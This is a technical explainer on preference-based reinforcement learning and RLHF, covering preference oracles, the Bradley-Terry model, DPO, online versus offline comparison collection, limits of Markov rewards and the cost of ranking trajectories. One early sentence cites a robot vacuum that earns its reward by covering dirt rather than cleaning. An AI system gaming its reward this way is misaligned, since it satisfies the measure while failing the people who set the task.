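# Preference oracles and rankings of trajectories: what human comparisons cost, and what online and offline collection change

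## Trajectories, comparisons and the two senses of online and offline

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine to act by showing people pairs of behaviours and asking which is better. Developers use them to fine-tune chatbots, and researchers have applied them to simulated robots and video games. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Collecting human answers takes time and money, so it matters how many a learner needs. It also matters whether people judge behaviour recorded earlier or behaviour the machine is producing now. Theoretical work on these questions usually replaces the person with an idealised judge, and often assumes that the judge's answers follow a single ranking of everything the machine could do.

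### Behaviour and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step and takes an action, and the state changes. The agent chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a trajectory as the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment as a continuous stretch of steps within it. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so a trajectory is a prompt with its complete response, or a whole conversation. Many papers on language models simplify this by treating the entire response as one action.

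In the classical setting, the agent also receives a numerical reward after each action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so a trajectory with rewards of 0, 2, −1 and 4 has a return of 5. Kaufmann and colleagues include a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, the same trajectory has a return of 0 + 1.8 − 0.81 + 2.92, or about 3.9. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

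Reward functions are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and can therefore earn the reward by covering the dirt up. They also describe a program that plans cancer treatment. It should avoid a patient's death above all else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. They add that when several goals compete, the designer must also decide how much weight to give each one, even though nobody may know the right weights.

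People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. It adds that demonstrations don't solve the problem when the machine is, say, a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person also can't reward the agent at every step, because training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a limited number of human judgements, fitted a reward function to them, and used that function to score the agent's behaviour. They asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

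### The preference oracle

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the idealised judge, or preference oracle, as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response wins. Querying the oracle means tossing a coin with that bias and recording the result. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the oracle is free of noise, and repeating a query always gives the same answer.

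Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define the same thing for trajectories in general and call it a comparison oracle. They require that the algorithm has actually generated both trajectories. A learner may not invent a trajectory just to get an informative answer, since a human judge might have no sensible view on, for instance, a screen of random pixels.

In experiments, the oracle is often a program, called a scripted labeler. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their tests with one that looked up the true reward of each segment and chose the segment with the higher reward. A scripted labeler's answers are instant, practically free and consistent with a ranking by construction, whereas people's answers may not fit any ranking. Experiments that rely on one can therefore measure how fast a method learns, but not whether human preferences form a ranking.

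### Orders, ties, gaps and cycles

Take a robot that carries a cup of tea across a room, and three of its runs, A, B and C.

Suppose first that the judge cares only about spilt tea, and that A spills least and C most. The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. This is a total order, because every pair has a winner and the preferences never form a cycle. If B and C instead spill the same amount, the judge prefers A to both and rates B and C equal. A ranking that allows such ties is strictly speaking a total preorder, though people often use "total order" loosely for both.

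The judge may also care about speed. A is fast and spills a little, B is slow and spills nothing, and C is slow and spills a little. A is better than C because it is faster, and B is better than C because it spills less. But a judge who can't say how much extra time is worth taking to avoid spilling tea can't rank A against B. The judge's preferences then form a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked.

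Preferences can also fail in a different way, by forming a cycle. Suppose the judge compares runs on speed, spillage and noise, and prefers whichever run does better on two of the three. From best to worst, the runs rank A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on spillage; and C, A, B on noise. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

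Wirth and colleagues write that strict preferences imply a total order, meaning that exactly one trajectory in each pair wins. This condition rules out ties and incomparable pairs, but it allows cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A total order therefore also requires transitivity, which means that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Real data collection needs a way to handle comparisons in which the rater picks no winner. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and let them choose the better one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that raters could not compare. The learner therefore received no information about any gaps in a rater's preferences.

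### From scores to answers, and back

The usual bridge between a ranking and noisy human answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every trajectory τ has a score R(τ), and that the chance of one trajectory beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If τ₁ leads by 0.9, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 0.71, so the judge picks τ₁ roughly seven times in ten. A lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

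Noise of this kind makes cycles hard to interpret. Suppose A leads B by 0.9 and B leads C by 0.9, so that A leads C by 1.8 and should win that comparison 86 per cent of the time. The underlying order is perfectly consistent, but if a judge answers each of the three questions once, independently, the answers form a cycle about one time in seven. A few contradictory answers therefore don't prove that there is no underlying ranking. For a noisy oracle, "agreeing with a total order" has to mean that the more probable answer to each question agrees with that order.

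Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards. Let R_θ be a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and let wᵢ and lᵢ be the winner and the loser of the i-th recorded comparison. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable:

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ σ(R_θ(wᵢ) − R_θ(lᵢ))

θ̂ = the θ that maximises log L(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(R_θ(wᵢ) − R_θ(lᵢ))

If the network already scores the winner 0.9 higher than the loser, the comparison contributes log 0.71, or −0.34. If it scores the winner 0.9 lower, the contribution is −1.24, and training can gain more by changing the two scores. Christiano and colleagues defined a clip's score as the sum of the predicted rewards along it, so that answers about clips yielded a reward for each step. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the better clip is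 obvious, and the plain formula would give such mistakes a probability near zero.

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of trajectory scores, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between them, and therefore the answers, unchanged. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes this point for stored preference data and notes that a uniform shift is harmless because it does not change which policy is best. The choice of the logistic curve is more contestable. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, observe that most methods assume a known link between returns and answers, often the logistic one, and call this assumption restrictive for something as complex as human preference.

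### Two readings of the ranking assumption

The Bradley-Terry model gives each trajectory a score, and any list of scores defines a total preorder, so the model always implies a ranking. But "people's preferences form a total order over trajectories" can mean two things.

On the weak reading, all the oracle's answers agree with some total order, even if nobody ever writes that order down. This is a claim about people, and it can be false. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object to the Bradley-Terry model because it requires transitivity. They cite evidence that human choices violate transitivity, especially when the "judge" is really a population of people who disagree. Their oracle assigns a preference probability to each pair without underlying scores, so cycles are possible. They therefore look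 for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison, instead of one with the highest score.

On the strong reading, the learner must be given the whole order before it can find a good policy. This claim is about learning, and it could be false even if everyone had perfectly ordered preferences. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for each task, a tiny fraction of the pairs available. The relevant measure is query complexity, the number of questions the judges answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment. A method can require few questions but many interactions, or the reverse.

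Both readings need testing, the weak one against studies of how people answer, and the strong one against proofs about what a learner does not need and experiments that count the comparisons used.

### Where the trajectories and the answers come from

A dataset of comparisons consists of the behaviour compared and the judgements on it. Each can be fixed before training or produced during training, independently of the other, which gives four combinations.

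| | Answers gathered before training | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded trajectories** | Direct preference optimization on a stored dataset | Active querying of recordings |
| **New trajectories from the current policy** | Standard RLHF, with a reward model fitted to old answers | Comparisons gathered throughout training |

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the common way to train a language model when everything is fixed. It skips the separate reward model by means of some algebra, which Dong and colleagues set out. Suppose the goal is a high reward r, less a penalty of strength η for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The best policy π* then gives a response a to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/η). Solving for the reward gives

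r(x,a) = η · log(π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. One can therefore substitute the policy being trained for π* and maximise the likelihood of the stored comparison outcomes directly. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one serves as its score. The stored responses often come from other language models and stay the same while the policy changes. The method's success then depends on coverage, meaning how well the compared trajectories represent those that good policies would produce.

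Researchers can also use recorded behaviour to ask new preference questions. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, start from a database of trajectories that an agent has already run, perhaps for quite different tasks. They fit several reward models to the answers so far and search the recordings for a pair of segments on which the models disagree. If a fraction p of the models ranks the first segment higher, disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split and zero when all the models agree. A person watches the two segments and answers, and the researchers refit the models. Finally, they train a policy on the recordings with the learned reward. The agent does not act during this process, which is useful where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. *OPRIDE* (2026) aims to ask fewer questions in the same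 setting.

Standard RLHF for language models reverses this. Developers first collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score well. The responses are new at each step, but the comparisons were all collected before this stage began. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model is therefore trained on one model's responses and used to score another's, and that the gap between the two can grow as training goes on.

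The method of Christiano and colleagues collects both new trajectories and new comparisons during training. While the policy acts and improves against the current reward model, people compare clips from its recent runs, and the reward model is refitted to all the answers collected so far. Dong and colleagues describe a version for language models that works in rounds. In each round, the latest policies answer a batch of prompts, the oracle compares the responses, and the results are added to the dataset before the next update. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that batched methods like this are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

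Some methods are hard to place in the table. Dong and colleagues could not afford human raters in every round, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used its labels instead. In terms of human information, their method belongs with standard RLHF, although they call it online. Guo and colleagues prompt a large language model to choose between two fresh responses. These comparisons are new, but no person makes them, and the annotating model's preferences were fixed before training began.

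The word "online" does not distinguish most of these differences. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, apply it to a method whose reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the offline method. Guo and colleagues define learning as online when the current policy generates the responses and an accessible judge labels them, whether that judge is a human, a reward model or a language model. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, shorten "online on-policy" to "online", which they describe as the usage in the literature. On-policy means that the training data come from the policy being trained.

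Other authors define the terms by access to the judge. For Ye and colleagues, online learning means that the learner can query the oracle during training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likewise contrasts a queryable oracle with a fixed dataset. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes ordinary RLHF as an online problem that the cost of human feedback has turned into an offline one, although the same procedure is online under Tang and colleagues' definition. When a paper reports that online training beat offline training, the advantage may therefore have come from fresh behaviour, fresh human answers or both, and only the answers take up raters' time.

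## What a complete ranking of trajectories would and would not tell a learner

Suppose a learner had a complete and truthful ranking of trajectories, without the many comparisons needed to build it. If chance plays no part and every run starts in the same state, the learner needs nothing else. A fixed plan of action then always produces the same trajectory, so the learner can choose the highest-ranked trajectory it is able to produce. The ranking is less useful when the learner needs a reward for each step, or when the same actions can lead to different trajectories.

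### Scores from a ranking

Any set of scores for trajectories implies a total preorder, and any total preorder of a finite set of trajectories can be represented by scores. One way is to group tied trajectories and number the groups upward from 0, starting with the lowest-ranked. If A beats B, B ties with C, and both beat D, the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Other numbers in the same order, such as 100, 3, 3 and −7, represent the ranking equally well.

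Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that scores like these treat every trajectory as a separate item. Two runs that differ only in their last action may have very different scores, and an agent may have to remember everything that has happened so far to choose well. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually avoid this by splitting the score into rewards for individual steps, but some rankings don't allow that.

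### Rankings that no step-by-step reward fits

Most algorithms expect a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. One kind of task they studied is a trajectory ordering, which is a ranking, possibly partial, of the trajectories of a given length from a given starting state. A reward function realises the ordering if the trajectories' returns are in the same order. Abel and colleagues proved that some orderings cannot be realised by any Markov reward.

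The smallest case needs one state, two actions called x and y, and two steps. The four trajectories are xx, xy, yx and yy. Suppose the judge wants the agent to repeat itself, and so ranks xx above xy and yy above yx. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards for the two actions, the ranking requires

r(x) + r(x) > r(x) + r(y), so r(x) > r(y)

r(y) + r(y) > r(y) + r(x), so r(y) > r(x)

They cannot both be true. Discounting the second step doesn't remove the contradiction, because it shrinks the second-step reward on both sides of each comparison by the same factor. Letting the reward change with the time step doesn't remove it either, since both comparisons depend only on the second step. With a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, a Markov reward can produce only two of the 24 possible strict rankings of these four trajectories: the order xx, xy, yx, yy and its reverse.

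Abel and colleagues prove their result with a similar case, in which the agent passes through two states and should take a different action in each. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same state-action pairs as the two bad ones, so their returns add up to the same total. The good trajectories therefore can't both beat both of the bad ones. A more familiar task with the same structure is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever it is.

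They also give a procedure for deciding whether an ordering has a Markov reward. The unknowns are the rewards, one for each state-action pair. A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of these unknowns, so each statement that one trajectory ranks above another becomes a linear inequality:

return(τ₁) ≥ return(τ₂) + ε

A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, then finds the rewards within a fixed range that make the margin ε as large as possible. These rewards realise the ordering if the largest margin is positive, and no Markov reward does if it is zero. For x and y, the two inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin can't be positive.

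The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which includes the ordering itself. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million possible action sequences to rank. The answer also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. In an experiment on a related kind of task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of "acceptable" policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable Markov reward. So failures also occur outside specially built examples. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't show how many of their actual goals would lack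 such a reward.

A simple remedy is to put more information into the state. If the state after the first step records whether the agent chose x or y, the second reward can depend on that choice and the contradiction disappears. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so a reward on the final word can depend on the whole response and can represent any ranking of finitely many responses. The problem is more likely to arise in robotics or games, where designers often leave most of the history out of the state. Abel and colleagues caution that rewards based on the full history may be impractical to learn, because the number of histories grows quickly with their length. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that many reward-learning methods assume that a Markov reward exists.

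### When the same actions lead to different outcomes

A ranking has a second limitation, which changing the state cannot fix. Suppose the tea-carrying robot has three new possible runs. In A it arrives quickly and spills nothing, in B it arrives slowly and spills nothing, and in C it drops the cup. The judge prefers A to B and B to C. The robot can take a safe route, which always gives B, or a risky one, which gives A or C with equal probability.

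| Scores of A, B and C | Value of the safe route | Value of the risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Risky |

Both sets of scores are consistent with the judge's ranking, but they lead to opposite choices. The first might belong to someone who hardly minds waiting, and the second to someone for whom late tea is almost as bad as none. To choose a route, the robot needs to know where B's score lies between those of C and A. If C scores 0, A scores 1, and the risky route gives A with probability p, the risky route is better exactly when p is greater than B's score.

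A ranking gives the robot ordinal information (which item is better), but the robot also needs cardinal information (how large one difference is compared with another). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows, for each source of data, which reward functions would produce exactly the same data and whether the remaining ambiguity could change the best policy. In most cases it could not, as long as the environment stayed the same. Noiseless comparisons were an exception, because ordinal information is insufficient when outcomes are uncertain.

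One of their results qualifies this conclusion by showing that the order can reveal some distances if the judge ranks all possible fragments of trajectories, of every length. A fragment's return is a sum of rewards, so each comparison gives an inequality between sums. In some environments these inequalities determine every reward up to a common scale, but in others they leave the relative sizes of the rewards largely undetermined.

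Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the problem remains even when a language model answers a single prompt, where the best policy is just to give the top-ranked response. Training keeps a model close to its starting point, and a model that improves on some prompts may get worse on others. When they followed 100 validation examples through a run of DPO, 27 per cent had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen.

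Developers have to choose between models that do well on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first, while another has slightly better wording on the other two. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the stylistic improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from an arbitrary set of feasible ones if it only has comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

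### What a judge's mistakes can reveal

Noise in the judge's answers can supply some of the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge is more likely to pick the better trajectory when the gap in scores is larger, so how often the judge picks it indicates the size of the gap. With the tea robot's first set of scores, A leads B by 0.1 and the judge picks A about 52 per cent of the time. With the second, A leads by 0.9 and the figure is about 71 per cent. If researchers could ask the same question often enough, they could tell the two sets apart. Repetition would not help with a judge who never made a mistake, because that judge would pick A every time in both cases.

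Comparisons with what Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann noise carry more information than perfect ones. This noise has the Bradley-Terry form, with a parameter for how sharply the judge discriminates. They show that if the parameter is known and the judge answers every possible question about trajectory fragments infinitely often, the frequencies of the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If the questions cover only complete trajectories from the starting state, some ambiguity remains, but it doesn't affect which policies are best.

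The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) base their theoretical analysis on a straight line instead, so the probability of choosing the better trajectory rises in proportion to its lead. This makes little difference in the tea example. If the answers follow the logistic curve with the first set of scores, someone who assumes a straight line will place B about 89 per cent of the way from C to A, instead of 90 per cent. The line and the curve nearly coincide for gaps this small, but they separate for larger ones.

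Wang and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong curve can reverse which action appears best. In their example, a judge chooses s₁ over s₂ 70 per cent of the time, s₂ over s₃ 80 per cent, and s₁ over s₃ 90.3 per cent. The logistic curve fits these frequencies with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight segments fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

Now let a safe action lead to s₂, and a risky one to s₁ with probability 0.61 and s₃ with probability 0.39. On the logistic scores the risky action is worth about −0.024, so the safe action, worth 0, is better. On the other scores the risky action is worth 0.005 and is better. (The published proof appears to have the two probabilities the wrong way round; as printed, both sets of scores favour the safe action.)

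The two curves lead to different choices only if the probability of s₁ lies between 0.60 and about 0.62, where the actions are close in value. The example proves that a learner can know the environment and every answer frequency perfectly and still be unable to identify the best action if it doesn't know the curve. Whether a slightly wrong curve usually causes serious harm is a separate question that the example doesn't settle.

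A judge who always picks the better outcome poses a more serious problem. The curve is then a step, and Wang and colleagues show that the best action can again be impossible to determine. In their example, which has the same structure as the tea robot's choice, the safe action is better if the scores are 0.5, 0 and −1, and the risky one is better if they are 1, 0 and −0.5. Both sets of scores fit the judge's answers perfectly. For their own algorithm, they therefore assume that the curve is known and that its slope never falls below some positive value.

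When a difference is easy to see, real judgements can come close to a step function, with people almost always choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Judges might choose the better response 99 per cent of the time in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model would then assign both the same difference in reward, about 4.6. The frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better, which need not match how much the improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum also note that datasets usually hold only one comparison of each pair, so they lack these frequencies and a reward model has to estimate differences in reward from patterns across different pairs.

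### Ranking gambles instead of outcomes

Decision theorists can obtain cardinal information more directly by asking about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In an uncertain environment, each policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries. A ranking of trajectories covers only the lotteries whose outcome is certain.

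To locate B between C and A, one can ask whether the judge prefers B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A scores 1, C scores 0, and the judge is indifferent when p is 0.9, then B scores 0.9. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that sorts the outcomes, then finds the probability at which the judge is indifferent for each one by repeatedly halving its possible range. Ten questions for each outcome narrow that range to about a thousandth.

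This works only if the judge's preferences between lotteries fit together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions in the 1940s. In the versions below, A, B and C can be lotteries themselves:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the judge prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a judge who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
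- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which concerns decision problems where some goals take absolute priority over others, explains continuity as requiring a lottery's value to change smoothly with its probabilities. In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple.

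Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a judge's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when each outcome has a score, called its utility, such that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The scores are unique except for their zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and neither affects which policy is best. If n trajectories are not all equally good, we can fix the scores of the best and the worst, and n − 2 break-even probabilities then determine the rest. Together, these scores determine the ranking of the infinitely many possible lotteries.

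People would find many of these questions hard to answer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) notes that a lottery over infinitely long trajectories contains far too much information for a person to process, and proposes comparing partial trajectories instead. It models a person's choice as depending on the rewards within a clip plus the value of the state in which the clip ends, which can represent what the person expects to happen next. A person judging a clip that stops just as the robot turns onto the risky route would then be implicitly judging a gamble, but their answer would depend on both what they want and how dangerous they believe the route to be.

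Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that the extra question added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time each example took. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on ordinary comparisons.

The amounts evidently contain some consistent information about strength of preference. But the first model was trained on the same quantity that the test measured, so it should have had some advantage, and nobody actually paid the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That evidence is weaker, because the model describes variation in repeated answers to one question, not the spread of values across different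 questions.

### From whole trajectories back to steps

The four conditions give each trajectory a utility, but they do not guarantee a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that does. Let u(h) be the utility of a sequence of events h, and let u(t·h) be the utility of the same sequence with one more step, t, placed in front. A Markov reward r exists exactly when, in addition to the four conditions,

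u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. They express the condition entirely in terms of preferences between lotteries, and a formal version of their theorem in the proof-checking language Lean accompanies the paper. In words, adding the same first step to two sequences may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

The judge who wants the agent to repeat itself breaks this rule, because x is the better second action after an initial x but the worse one after an initial y. Bowling and colleagues trace one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples to the same violation. Another counterexample distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject it because they define goals as preferences about what happens, and the two policies produce identical behaviour.

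Their reply changes the question from whether rewards can express every goal to which conditions a goal must meet for rewards to express it. It doesn't establish that people's goals meet those conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That defence is less helpful for preference-based learning, which can infer the goal only from people's choices.

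### Best policies that no reward describes

Some goals violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions but still have an optimal policy. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) begin with a judge who ranks all lotteries over trajectories. They call a policy optimal if, from every point the agent can reach, no other policy leads to a lottery that the judge prefers.

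A total preorder over lotteries doesn't guarantee that any policy is best at every point in a run. In one counterexample, the judge wants the agent to take an action often if the run is certain to begin with a particular event, and seldom otherwise. Before the run starts, the event is only possible, so the best plan avoids the action. Once the event has happened, the best plan takes the action, so no policy is best at both points.

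Colaço Carr and colleagues rule out such reversals with a weaker form of independence, called consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with C at the same odds must leave the B mixture at least as good as the A mixture, though mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie. They prove that a total preorder with this property always has an optimal policy in a finite problem. One can find it by working backwards from the last step, choosing at each point the action whose resulting lottery ranks highest. This requires only comparisons among the actions available at each point, not the whole ranking.

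Their main example is a judge who treats some outcomes as an unacceptable risk. If a policy has no chance of causing a disaster, its value is the average of an ordinary score u. If the probability of disaster is q > 0, its value is β·exp(q), where β is lower than every possible u and negative, so that the value falls as the risk grows. With β = −1 and ordinary scores between 0 and 1, a 10 per cent risk gives a value of about −1.11 and a 20 per cent risk about −1.22. Every safe policy therefore ranks above every risky one, and risky policies are ranked only by their probability of disaster.

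No reward function can express this ranking, even if the reward depends on the full history. The judge prefers an excellent safe run to a mediocre safe one, but rates them equally once each carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Any average of scores would still favour the excellent run. The ranking also violates continuity, because the value drops sharply as soon as the risk rises above zero, and no gamble between the excellent run and the disaster is exactly as good as the mediocre run.

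If a designer replaces the rule with a penalty of a million points for a disaster, and the excellent run is worth one point more than the mediocre one, an agent that maximises average reward will accept a risk of disaster of slightly less than one in a million to get the excellent run. The designer of the cancer-treatment program described by Wirth and colleagues faced the same difficulty.

The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem to. Colaço Carr and colleagues count a reward as expressing the judge's preferences only if it reproduces the ranking of all lotteries, but a reward can produce a good policy in one finite environment without doing that. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so some smallest difference separates the levels of risk they carry, and a penalty that is large enough compared with that difference will lead to a policy that the judge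 considers optimal. The required penalty depends on the environment, however, so a designer who doesn't know how small the risks can be won't know how large to make it.

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a judge who uses a second criterion only to break exact ties on the first, which violates only continuity. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a judge wants the fastest robot whose average spillage stays within a limit. The judge prefers a slow, clean policy to a fast, messy one because the messy one exceeds the limit. Mixing each policy equally with one that spills nothing may leave both averages within the limit, and the judge then prefers the faster mixture.

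Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards for goals like these. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including logical formulas about what must happen over time and rewards with several dimensions. As defined in their paper, all 17 still produce a total preorder over policies, but they differ in which preorders they can produce. Subramani and colleagues argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with existing methods.

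### Leaving some pairs unranked

All these approaches assume completeness, so they cannot represent a judge who leaves some pairs unranked. The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to comparisons of trajectories.

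Raters in Drago and colleagues' framework can say that the first trajectory is better, that the second is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare. Drago and colleagues instead treat an answer of "incomparable" as evidence that the trajectories do well on different objectives. They score each trajectory separately on each objective and assume that designers know how many objectives there are.

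Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each of the four answers a strength, and makes the probability of an answer proportional to the exponential of its strength. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's leads on each. The strengths are

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ·√2·s + β, where s is the standard deviation of δ₁ and δ₂

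The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the rater gives the last two answers (γ here is not a discount factor). In this example, α and γ are 1 and β is 0. If one tea-carrying run is better than another by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on spillage, the standard deviation is 2, and the model predicts that the rater will answer "incomparable" about 78 per cent of the time. If the run is better by 2 on both objectives, the standard deviation is 0, and the model predicts that the rater will prefer it about 66 per cent of the time.

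The extra answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the function that training minimises is convex in the difference between the two scores, so a search cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in clear-cut cases can keep the function convex for all four answers. A conflict between objectives looks the same whichever trajectory comes first, so "incomparable" has to become likely in two opposite directions while remaining unlikely in between.

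If the judge has only a partial order, there may also be no single best policy. A learner can at most find the policies that no other policy beats on every objective. A fast robot that spills a little and a slow one that spills nothing could both be among them. Someone still has to decide which robot to use, because the judge declined to make the comparisons that would settle it.

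## How many comparisons a complete ranking needs, and how reward models avoid it

On the strong reading of the ranking assumption, a learner would have to recover the judge's whole ranking by asking for comparisons. This is impractical even with a judge who never makes a mistake, because even a small environment has too many trajectories.

### The cost of sorting every trajectory

A deterministic environment in which the agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) trajectories, which form about 550 billion pairs. At five seconds per comparison, a person would need about 760 million hours to compare every pair.

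Transitivity lets a learner skip most of these pairs. But N trajectories can stand in N! different orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and even the best question only halves the number of orders that remain. The learner therefore needs at least

log₂(N!) ≈ N log₂ N − 1.44N

answers. For N = 1,048,576 this comes to about 19.5 million, and standard methods such as merge sort need only slightly more. At five seconds each, that is 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.

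Each extra step doubles the number of trajectories and slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons. The problem is far worse for language, where a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 pieces, too many even to list.

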